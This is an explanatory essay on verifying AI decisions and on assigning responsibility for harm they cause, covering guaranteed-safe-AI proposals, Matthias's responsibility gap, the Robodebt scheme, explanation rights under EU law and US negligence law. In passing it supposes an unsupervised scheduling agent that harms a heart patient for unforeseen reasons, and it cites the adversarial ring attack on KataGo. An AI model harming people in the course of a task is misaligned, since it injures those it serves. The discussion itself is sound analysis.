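Experts can disagree about whether a property is too weak. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, exists. Proving this is one part of a million-dollar prize problem. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official prize description excludes "weak existence". Roughly, this means showing that a series of approximations has some limit, without showing that the limit has the properties physicists need. Woit argues that OpenAI proved less than its announcement suggested, but he doesn't point to a mistake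 in the proof. A proof checker could not have revealed such a gap between the proof and the announcement.

For many decisions, no algorithm can check whether the answer is right. When an employer chooses between applicants, nothing in their files determines who would do the job best, and the employer never sees how the rejected ones would have done. People disagree about what makes a criminal sentence correct, so there is no agreed specification to check it against. A program can still check parts of these decisions, such as whether a sentence is within the legal limits or whether changing an applicant's sex in the file would change the score. An employer could also ask a second language model to review the first one's choice. This may catch mistakes, but the second model is also a heuristic, so its approval doesn't guarantee that the choice is right.

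### Could this make advanced AI safe?

Some researchers want to use this design for AI systems in general, including ones too capable for people to supervise directly. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose three components: a model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that, according to the model, the AI's actions meet the specification. The proof could put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

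This approach is attractive because people wouldn't need to understand or trust the AI. It could write both a plan and a proof that the plan is safe, and a small checker would decide whether to allow the plan. The objection that such proofs would be far too long and difficult to write is much weaker than it was in 2024, now that AI has written a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Andrew Dickson raises a different objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the world is only as good as the model that connects those symbols to the world. Nobody has a model of human bodies or societies detailed enough to prove that a plan won't harm anyone, or the measurements to put into it. Better theorem provers don't supply either. The ACAS X proofs needed only a model of two aircraft and a definition of a collision, but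 they still had to assume that the other pilot flew straight.

Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact if its errors are on the safe side. The collision proof could allow for every turn the other aircraft can physically make, although the controller might then raise many needless alarms. Engineers can also monitor the assumptions during use and switch to a simple backup when an assumption fails, much as LeanPlan does not apply its estimates to a problem that breaks its stated rules. This works when there is a safe backup and time to switch.

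The approach is most convincing when the specification is about software itself, for example that a program never reads memory it shouldn't or that a compiler preserves the meaning of the code. Engineers can state such properties precisely, and AI can now do much of the work of proving them. "Do not cause serious harm" is harder to specify precisely, because people would first have to agree on which harms count and then define them in terms a program can check.

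## Deciding who is responsible for a decision

A checker can show that a decision meets its specification, but somebody chose the specification and somebody decided to act on the result. If the decision causes harm, an assessor has to find out who these people were and what they knew.

Suppose an ambulance arrives too late after one program ranked the emergency calls by urgency and another planned the route. Five questions cover the choices people made beforehand.

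| Question | In the ambulance service | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | The managers who asked for the lowest average waiting time | The contract and the written specification |
| Who chose the method and accepted its error rate? | The supplier's engineers, and the manager who approved their figures | Design documents and signed approvals |
| Who tested it? | The team that tried it on past calls | The test report, including the cases it left out |
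| Who put it to this use? | The official who extended a city system to the countryside | The decision to extend it, with its reasons |
| Who could have stopped it? | The dispatcher on duty, supervisors, inspectors | Complaints, warnings, and the rules on overriding the program |

The questions roughly follow the order in which people make these choices, and each choice limits the later ones. An investigator who starts at the bottom is likely to blame the dispatcher, who was closest to the harm but may have had only 20 seconds to decide and no permission to override the ranking. Several people can also be responsible. A manager who accepted a bad error rate is just as responsible if an inspector later ignored the complaints.

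### When an algorithm fails and when a heuristic fails

If the route planner runs A* with estimates that never exceed the true remaining time, its route is provably the fastest on the map. If a faster route turns out to have existed, an investigator has only a few places to look for the fault. The specification may have been wrong because a manager asked for the shortest distance instead of the shortest time. The data may have omitted a closed bridge. Or a programmer may have implemented the estimates incorrectly, dividing distances by the average speed instead of the highest, so that the proof no longer applied. A different person is responsible for each fault, and the investigator can often identify the fault by correcting one thing at a time and rerunning the planner. Sometimes nobody is at fault, for example if the bridge closed a minute before the ambulance reached it.

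The program that ranks calls is a learned heuristic. Suppose it gave low priority to a man whose heart attack had unusual symptoms. The engineers may find that the code and the data were as intended. The program had missed 2% of urgent calls in tests, and a manager had accepted that rate. A service with 10,000 urgent calls a year should expect about 200 misses. Anyone who read the test report could have predicted that the program would miss some callers like him, though not which ones.

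The investigation therefore turns to the manager's reasons for accepting 2%. If human call-takers miss 5%, accepting 2% may have been a good decision, even though it ended badly for this man. It was a worse decision if a nurse could have phoned the low-ranked callers back at little cost. If the program misses 6% in real use, how it was tested and used becomes more important. The investigator also has to rule out an ordinary bug, because "it's only 98% accurate" is a convenient excuse for a programming mistake.

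### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. Matthias gives the best-known argument for this in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starting with ordinary machines, which come with a manual describing what they will do. An operator who follows the manual can control the machine, and so is responsible for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible instead. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

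The argument that learning machines break this arrangement has six premises:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. As programming moves from written instructions to neural networks and evolved programs, programmers lose this control, because they can no longer read what they have made and check it for errors.
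3. The machine's behaviour depends increasingly on the people and situations it meets in use, whose influence nobody can typically predict or control.
4. Useful machines must go on learning while they work, so they will make mistakes while they work.
5. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it is too fast, has better information than they do, or works where no expert is available.
6. Society can't do without these machines, because simpler and verifiable programs can't do the same jobs.

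Some harms will therefore have nobody who can justly be held responsible for them. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from traffic in a tall building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and a costly meeting goes ahead without him. The manufacturer may even have a proof that the lift's waiting times will eventually reach the minimum but, like the convergence proofs for Monte Carlo tree search, it doesn't guarantee a short wait for a particular passenger on a particular morning.

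Only the third premise depends on unpredictability, which matters because the first premise requires knowledge. If the manufacturer could foresee what the lift would do, being unable to read its network would hardly excuse anyone. The fourth premise weakens the excuse of unpredictability, because if mistakes are unavoidable, the manufacturer knows before selling any lifts that there will be some.

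The argument also doesn't apply to every program that uses heuristics. Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct an expert system's rules, so a program like MYCIN would leave no responsibility gap, even though its answers come with no guarantee. The fourth premise doesn't fit many current language models very well either. Their developers usually keep the weights fixed between releases, so customers can test the version they will use. The premise fits better when a model works as an agent that keeps notes and acts on them weeks later.

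### Responsibility for taking a known risk

One reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing the particular harm. Not knowing which pedestrian the car will hit doesn't excuse a driver with worn brakes. Similarly, whoever released the lift or the call-ranking program is responsible for deciding to expose people to errors at a certain rate.

Matthias anticipates this reply. In a footnote, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point and adds that no safer system may have been available. In another, he considers statistics, such as 97% of lifts running within 1% of their best performance, and dismisses them as "not a useful answer to the responsibility question" because they don't guarantee against errors. This seems wrong. The figure is what one needs to judge whether selling the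 lift was reasonable, even though it can't show who caused the executive's half-hour wait.

Matthias's medical example shows how much responsibility we can still assign using this reply. A program looks for lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms, and Matthias concludes that the programmer did the best possible and can't justly be blamed. But the designers chose to frighten more healthy people in order to miss fewer sick ones, which is a decision about who will bear the errors. That decision may well be right, and we can ask the people who made it to defend it.

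The reply fails when nobody could reasonably have known about the risk. People had used KataGo for about three years before researchers discovered the ring attack. If something important had depended on those games, it would be hard to blame the developer for the first loss, but much easier to blame them for a loss a year later. The reply also leaves no one to blame when the risk was known and worth taking. The man with the heart attack may then have been harmed by a good decision, and the service may owe his family an explanation and compensation even though no one did anything wrong.

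### Responsibility without control of each outcome

Another reply is that responsibility doesn't require control over each outcome. Employers often have to pay for mistakes their employees made while unsupervised. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) reviews several proposals of this sort. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. Some makers of self-driving cars have already promised to take responsibility for any accidents their cars cause. Nyholm treats a machine's actions as a collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage them, and who therefore remain responsible.

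These arrangements work well for compensation but badly for blame. An injured passenger can collect from a carmaker without proving that any engineer was careless, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to make its cars safer. But if a general signs a form accepting responsibility for a weapon, and the weapon then kills civilians in a way that no one could have foreseen, punishing the general looks more like scapegoating than justice. Where these arrangements depend on a voluntary promise, they also cover only the people who make it.

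Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a stricter standard, which they call meaningful human control. The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people in charge, and somebody must understand what it can do and how it affects the world. A buyer can use this as a test before anything goes wrong. If nobody in the ambulance service has that understanding, the service shouldn't be using the program. The test is less helpful after an accident, since it may only confirm that nobody had the control they should have had. One can then ask who decided to go ahead without it. Johnson, whom Lima and colleagues also cite, argues that responsibility gaps arise only from such decisions, not from the technology itself.

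### Whether gaps are rare, or sometimes acceptable

Several philosophers doubt that there is much of a responsibility gap. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue that everyday ideas about responsibility are robust enough to apply to new technology. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a special gap, because people have several ways of holding one another responsible and can adapt them to harm done by machines. Peter Königs asks those who worry about gaps to specify when one occurs and explain why it would be so bad.

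Matthias supplies some evidence for their side with the example of an engineer on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss, as it does for other accidents. Harm for which nobody is responsible therefore already occurs, and a learning machine would threaten the moral order in the way Matthias fears only if it caused much more of this harm, or a worse kind.

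Much of the dispute comes from the word "responsible", which can mean deserving blame, owing an explanation, owing money, or having a duty to prevent the next accident. Matthias deliberately treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. If we separate them, his argument shows at most that nobody may deserve blame for a particular error. Someone can still owe the victim money and an account of what happened. Cases where nobody is responsible in any sense are therefore rare, but a family that wants to know whose fault a death was may still not get an answer.

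John Danaher argues that a responsibility gap can sometimes be welcome. Some choices are tragic, such as which of two patients gets the only ventilator, and whoever makes them carries a heavy burden even after choosing well. Handing the choice to a machine may spare people that burden. But someone still has to decide how the machine will rank patients, so the burden moves from a doctor at the bedside to a committee a year earlier. That may be kinder and even fairer, but only if everyone can see that the committee made the choice.

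### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of whether unpredictable machines are the main obstacle to assigning responsibility, because its central rule was simple arithmetic. If they are, responsibility for the scheme should be easy to assign. The Department of Human Services used the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly understated their earnings.

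Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office usually had a record only of an employer's total payments to a person over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt divided that total evenly over the fortnights. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. In the other 13 she earns nothing, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Her yearly total is A$26,000, so averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.

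Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With earnings of A$1,000, she would have been entitled to only A$50. Although she owes nothing, the rule therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to A$6,435.

Another person might earn A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, hide it in 13 of them, and really owe A$5,850. Both people have the same yearly total, so no calculation from that total alone can tell them apart. Averaging is an algorithm for finding an average, but it is a heuristic for finding what someone earned in a given fortnight, and it works when earnings are steady. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the later inquiry, points out that students were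 especially unlikely to meet this condition, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

In 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on how this happened. Its findings answer most of the five questions.

Ministers had made it very clear that they wanted savings from welfare, and officials drew up a proposal to deliver them. The budget package that contained the scheme was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years, according to the commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

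Officials in Human Services chose the method, and they had evidence of its error rate before the scheme began. *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. The figure doesn't show how large the differences were or how many people owed nothing, but it was a clear warning. That year, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which looked after welfare law, advised that debts calculated this way might be inconsistent with the legislation.

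The testing was poor. About 60% of the 2,600 people in the 2015 pilots didn't respond to the department, far more than the budget had assumed. This mattered because the system averaged the income of people who didn't reply. Officials drafted a briefing on the pilots for the head of the department but held it back. Nobody properly evaluated the pilots or tried out the online screens on users before the full launch in September 2016.

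The most important change was that the department began using mismatches between tax and welfare records to decide who owed money. Staff had compared these records for years, but had used a mismatch only as a heuristic for choosing which files to examine. They examined about 20,000 a year, contacting the person and asking the employer for details if necessary. They seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the person's agreement. Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 cases, and a mismatch was enough to create a debt unless the person could disprove it. People had to account for earnings from up to five years before, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

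It is harder to say who approved this use. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed to further work on a proposal that, according to the document he signed, would need a change in the law. The version that went to a Cabinet committee the next month left out averaging and stated that income would be assessed in the same way as before. The commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal problem had disappeared.

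Many people could have stopped the scheme. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, asked whether it was legal, and officials gave him a false account of the 2014 advice. In March that year a tribunal member ruled that averaging was unlawful, but the department didn't appeal and carried on averaging. In 2018 a law firm reached the same conclusion in a draft. Officials paid for the draft but never had it finalised. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, had also advised against it.

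The lack of a human in the loop was only part of the problem with the Robodebt scheme, though people often draw that lesson and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* calls it the report's key message. In 2017 the minister for human services added a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income, yet averaging still contributed to between about 52% and 66% of debts over the next three financial years. Staff who must apply a wrong rule can't do much about it. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes newer Australian assessment programs whose results staff can't change at all. People who appeal can get a new assessment, but the program decides that result too.

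### Who answered for Robodebt

The government refunded A$746 million in Robodebt payments to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. The scheme cost A$565 million more than it saved. Money could not undo all of the harm. Two women told the commission about their sons, who had both died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme.

Assigning blame took much longer. The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. Mark Withnell, a manager in Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who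 had been head of Human Services. It referred nobody for prosecution because there wasn't enough admissible evidence.

The Royal Commission had concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and kept quiet. The later finding doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the second body applied a legal definition of corruption, and someone can fail badly in a job without meeting it. But eleven years after Cabinet's approval, two official inquiries had still not produced an agreed list of who was to blame.

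Robodebt was a conventional program that neither learned nor behaved unpredictably. Matthias thought that people can always identify an error in such a program, fix it, and hold the programmer responsible. The arithmetic error was easy to identify, but the programmer who divided by 26 was hardly the person to blame. Responsibility was contested because two departments shared the work, officials concealed legal advice, and important discussions left little or no record. The rule was also easy to explain, but the debt notices didn't explain it, so recipients couldn't see how the department had calculated the debt.

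### Whether explanations shift the blame

Lima and colleagues warned in 2022 that explanations given after a decision can make it harder to hold the right people responsible. They start from the view that we blame someone for acting on bad reasons. A program that gives reasons for rejecting a loan may seem to have reasons, and people may then blame the program instead of the company that built it.

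They also think an explanation can shift responsibility to the person affected. If a bank tells an applicant that a larger deposit would have led to approval, the applicant may seem responsible for the outcome, even if they could never have raised the money. The company writing the explanation chooses which facts to include, so it could deliberately encourage either impression.

Earlier research on blame supported this argument, and Lima tested part of it the following year with two of the same colleagues. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people in total. Simple explanations had no effect on how much people blamed the AI system, its developers or its users. When the explanation was openly discriminatory, for example citing race or gender, people blamed the developers and users more, but did not blame the AI system more.

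In the later studies, how much participants blamed developers depended largely on whether the decision seemed unfair, while how much they blamed users depended more on how harmful it seemed. Neither made much difference to how much they blamed the machine, which depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame machines at all. Participants who thought it did make sense blamed the machine about as much as the people involved.

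The results count against the simplest form of the warning, that an explanation by itself shifts blame to the machine. They even suggest that an explanation can help people blame the right party when it reveals a bad reason. But the studies measured blame for machines, developers and users, so they don't show whether explanations shift blame to the people affected by a decision. They also didn't test explanations that a company designs to protect itself.

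Robodebt shows that an organisation can shift blame to the people affected without explaining anything. When critics objected to averaging, officials called it a "last resort" for people who had failed to provide better information. This made a wrong debt look like the recipient's fault, although many recipients had never received the letter or no longer had the payslips.

### "Nobody can understand it" as an excuse

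In *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll rejects the opposite excuse, that the system is too complicated for anyone to explain. He argues that people build and operate every system for some purpose, and that somebody always decides it is good enough for that purpose. Even if no one can trace how a network reached one answer, outsiders can examine what it was for, what its makers assumed, how they tested it and what results it has had. Calling a system inscrutable draws attention to its machinery and away from the people with the power to use or withdraw it.

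The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on progress in interpreting neural networks. The ambulance service can't say why its program underrated one caller, but it can say who accepted a 2% miss rate and on what evidence. If nobody looked at the miss rate, that also bears on who is responsible, and it counts against the service. The argument is less useful to the caller's family, who may want to know why the program failed in this case, and for whom test reports are a poor substitute for an explanation.

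It also works only if the records exist. Lima and colleagues describe Kroll's later proposal of traceability, under which people should be able to understand a system's outputs from how it was designed and developed. This requires an open design process, results that others can reproduce, and structured logs. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that government departments open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, explain automated decisions in plain language, and give people a clear way to have them reviewed.

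Publishing the rule would have exposed the averaging in Robodebt, but not the legal advice or the 95% figure. The commission therefore also recommended that new budget proposals include any legal advice on whether the law would have to change, and that departments record the assumptions and data behind their expected savings. It also recommended that the public service set standards for documenting important decisions. An organisation buying a neural network could keep similar records, including the error rate it accepted and the names of the person who accepted it and someone with the authority to switch the system off.

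## Meeting legal duties to explain decisions and answer for harm

An organisation that keeps such records can show who chose a system and why. It may also have legal duties to explain its decisions to the people the system affects, and to pay if the system harms someone. Few of these duties depend on whether the system runs an algorithm or a heuristic. European guidance that mentions heuristics tends to exempt them.

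The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most of its duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. A deployer such as a bank or hospital first has to find out whether its software counts as an AI system.

### What counts as an AI system

The Act defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), published in February and finalised in July, treat the ability to infer as essential. A system doesn't have to keep learning after its release to qualify.

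The Commission looks for this inference largely in how people built the system, so one of two identical programs could count as an AI system while the other does not. Suppose two lenders start every applicant at 400 points, add 5 for each year at the current address and subtract 40 for each missed payment. Managers at the first lender agreed these numbers in a meeting, while a program at the second worked them out from past loans. Because a machine inferred only the second lender's numbers, there is a clear case for calling the second scorecard an AI system, but not the first.

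The guidelines also list software that may fall outside the definition even though it can infer in a narrow way. One group is "systems based on classical heuristics", which use rules drawn from experience to find approximate solutions when an exact one is impractical. A chess program that combines minimax with a heuristic evaluation function is given as an example, because it can assess positions without having learned from data. On this reasoning, Deep Blue, whose makers set most of its weights by hand, would fall outside the definition, but AlphaZero would not.

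This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. They count early medical expert systems as AI, which would include MYCIN, although specialists helped write its rules and it learned nothing from data. They also count "search and optimisation methods", and minimax is a search method. The chess example supports the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' complaint in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). A chess program with no guarantee about its moves does not count as AI, but a route planner that runs A* with a proof of optimality might, because it searches.

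A deployer can't safely rely on the exclusion, because the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can settle what the definition means. The guidelines also exclude certain systems connected with long-established methods such as logistic regression, which many lenders use to compute credit scores, yet the Act lists assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use. A lender could therefore argue either way about whether the Act covers an old scorecard.

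*Defining AI* (2025), by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, points out that the AI Act doesn't directly apply to rule-based systems that fall outside its definition of AI. Robodebt's averaging, a fixed rule that officials chose, would probably have fallen outside the definition. But data protection law covers fully automated decisions about people whether or not the software is AI, and the EU's new product liability rules cover software in general. Classifying a system as AI may also change little, since the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

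### What a rejected customer has a right to know

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as too poor. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. The administrative court in Vienna then had to decide what the customer should receive. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the court's list included the data behind the score and the mathematical formula.

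The CJEU ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025) that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The company can't meet this duty just by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to the CJEU's press release, the explanation must also enable the customer to challenge the decision. The Court said it could be useful to tell the customer how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

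The lenders' scorecard shows why this can be more useful than a formula. Suppose an applicant needs 400 points, has lived at the same address for two years and has missed one payment. The score is 400 + 10 − 40 = 370. A useful explanation would be that the missed payment lowered the score by 40 points, and that without it the applicant would have scored 410 and been accepted. An applicant who never missed a payment now knows that the file is wrong. The applicant could not have learned this from the formula alone, because it doesn't contain the applicant's data. Real scores can also combine hundreds of terms, and few customers could work out from the formula which ones mattered.

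This is a contrastive explanation, and the company must give it whether or not the decision came with a guarantee. A certificate of optimality, such as the dispatcher's list of prices, would probably fail the Court's test because it doesn't show which facts about a person affected the decision. With a learned heuristic, the company can change one item of data, run the model again and report whether the decision changes, even if nobody understands the network. It should also state which other data must stay the same for that result to hold.

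A company that claims its formula is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. A credit agency may still be responsible even if the phone company made the final decision. In 2023 the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives it relies on it heavily.

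Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* describes two regulations that the Commission proposed in November 2025, one on AI and one that would change the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The first became law in July 2026. The Commission's draft of the second would let a company use a fully automated decision when entering into a contract, even if a person could have made that decision instead. A deployer should check whether this has become law before relying on it. The change concerns when a company may automate a decision, so it would not remove the duty to explain one.

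### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only to fully automated decisions, but at many banks and employers a member of staff confirms the software's recommendation. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the newer right in the AI Act covers these decisions too. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

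It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. A published version of *Article 86* from before the July amendment gives its start date as 2 August 2026, and the amendment didn't list Article 86 among the provisions it postponed. But it postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which include the rules on what makes a system high-risk. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

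A rejected applicant can therefore argue that the right has existed since August 2026. The bank can reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 does not yet require an explanation. The bank seems to have the better argument, especially about a system it already uses. The bank would still be wise to prepare, because it can't describe the system's role without knowing how often staff depart from its recommendations. If they almost never do, telling the applicant that a person made the decision would be misleading.

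### The case against requiring explanations

Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023) that the law should not require explanations of complex models. They object mainly to explanations constructed after the decision. A developer may fit a simple model to the outputs of a complex one, much as LIME does around a single case, and use the simple model to explain the decision to the applicant. But the simple model didn't make the decision, and even if its outputs match the complex model's for 95% of applicants, the two models may produce those outputs in different ways.

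Babic and Cohen conclude that explanations added after a model has made a decision often can't guide what people do next, reveal the real reasons for the decision, or justify blaming anyone. When people need the real reasons, Babic and Cohen would prefer a model that people can understand from the start, even though it may be less accurate. They want regulators to be open about choosing between accuracy and understanding. In medicine, for example, patients might do better with an accurate model that nobody can understand.

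The objection is convincing against approximate explanations, and the example in which SHAP gave a score of zero to the only input that mattered supports it. It is weaker against statements about what would have changed the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such statements in 2017 to help people understand, contest and alter decisions without having to examine the model's inner workings. A company can find these statements by running the same model that made the decision, so they can be exactly true of that model. The solver-based methods of Ignatiev and colleagues also prove them.

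The objection is still partly right, because several changes might each have reversed a decision, and the company chooses which to mention. If the company replaces the model next month, an applicant who has made the suggested change may be rejected again. Still, for the phone contract, an explanation costs the company little and can expose wrong data. When a program reads a patient's scan, the patient may learn more from how often it is wrong about similar patients than from an explanation.

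### Foreseeability in negligence

In the United States, an injured person can sue for negligence. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines how this would work when an autonomous AI agent causes the injury. The person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that they were injured, that the breach in fact caused the injury, and that the connection between the breach and the injury was close enough (proximate cause). Foreseeability matters for three of these five elements.

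| Stage | What foreseeability means there | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Whether the defendant should have had this kind of harm, or this person, in mind | The judge |
| Breach | How likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was, compared with the available precautions | The jury |
| Proximate cause | Whether the injury was of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk | The jury |

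The outcome can depend on how broadly the court describes the harm. In the case of the man whose heart attack the call-ranking program rated as not urgent, two descriptions could both be true. His family's lawyer would say that the program ranked an urgent call too low, which anyone who had read about the 2% miss rate could foresee. The supplier's lawyer would say that the program treated jaw pain, a calm voice and a young age as a sign of a dental problem, which nobody foresaw.

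American courts disagree on which kind of description to use. At the breach stage, most don't require the exact injury to be foreseeable. Abungu repeats law professor Jonathan Cardi's example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they took the same risk. At the proximate cause stage, courts tend to look more closely at the particular injury and how it happened. At the duty stage, Cardi found that most courts examine the plaintiff's particular injury or risk, and only a handful consistently consider a general category of harm. Arizona and Wisconsin don't consider foreseeability at the duty stage. The family's claim might therefore reach a jury in one state but not in another.

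Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for weighing precautions in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose nurses who phoned low-ranked callers back would catch 100 of the program's 200 misses a year, and one miss in 50 causes an injury with a $500,000 loss. The calls would prevent two such injuries a year, or $1 million of harm. Under this formula, doing without the nurses is careless if they cost $300,000 a year but not if they cost $3 million.

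A heuristic's measured error rate can help the injured person because it gives the probability of harm (P) and shows that the defendant knew about it. An algorithm may have no such error rate, but its users can still foresee that maps go out of date and that managers sometimes specify the wrong goal.

### Whether unpredictable behaviour breaks the chain

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Andrew Selbst expects injured people to lose many negligence cases against users of AI, such as doctors and drivers. A doctor can foresee that a diagnostic program will sometimes be wrong, but often can't tell when, and may have had good reason to follow it. The error then looks less like the doctor's fault than a statistical certainty built into the tool. Courts usually adapt negligence law as they learn how people should use a new technology, but Selbst doubts they can do so here unless legislation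 at least requires AI to be interpretable.

Some lawyers think unpredictability could also defeat a claim against someone who was clearly careless. Abungu cites Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland, who argue that an AI system's unforeseeable act often breaks the causal link between a human error and the injury. Suppose a hospital fails to supervise the agent that schedules its operations, the agent moves a heart patient to the bottom of the list for a reason nobody had imagined, and the patient dies. The hospital could admit its neglect and still argue that the agent's behaviour, rather than the neglect, caused the death. This resembles Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap, but it concerns compensation as well as blame.

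Courts have long dealt with events that come between a careless act and an injury. In the English case of *Scott v. Shepherd* (1773), a man threw a lit firework into a crowded market. Two other people threw it onward to protect themselves or their goods, and it put out someone's eye. The court held the first man liable. Maarten Herbosch and Gabriel Weil take a similar view of AI, under which a developer who could foresee the general kind of harm may still be liable even if it came about in an unusual way. A hospital that lets a program schedule surgery can foresee that the program may rank a patient too low, even without knowing why it would.

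Abungu adds a moral argument for describing the harm broadly. Developers choose large neural networks over decision trees and other readable models because the networks perform better. They also decide to specify a goal and let the system find its own way of reaching it. The resulting opacity and unpredictability are consequences of their choices, so it would be unfair to let them use either as a defence. Abungu considers three replies:

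- Unpredictability is inherent in such complex systems. Abungu answers that developers chose the complexity and could have paid more attention to its consequences.
- Companies spend heavily on interpretability research. Abungu regards this as an attempt to repair a problem they created by putting performance first.
- The whole industry builds systems this way. Courts have often held that a common practice can still be careless.

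The first reply is stronger than Abungu allows. Nobody knows how to build a readable decision tree that can do what a current language model does, so for many jobs the choice is between an opaque system and none. An opaque system may also be safer, for example if it misses fewer urgent calls than a readable one. But Abungu's main conclusion doesn't depend on whether developers could have avoided opacity. It is enough that they knew the system was unpredictable when they released it.

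The proposed reform is fairly modest and concerns physical and mental injuries from agents that work with little or no human oversight. At the duty stage, judges would accept broad categories of foreseeable harm, such as injuries from an agent's malfunction, misuse or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). Juries would still examine the details when deciding on breach and proximate cause, so a developer wouldn't have to pay for every freak accident.

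### Liability without fault in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids much of this argument because the injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. As The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains, the directive treats software as a product even when it runs in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It covers hand-written rules as well as neural networks, so a chess-like heuristic that falls outside the AI Act is not exempt from the directive. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

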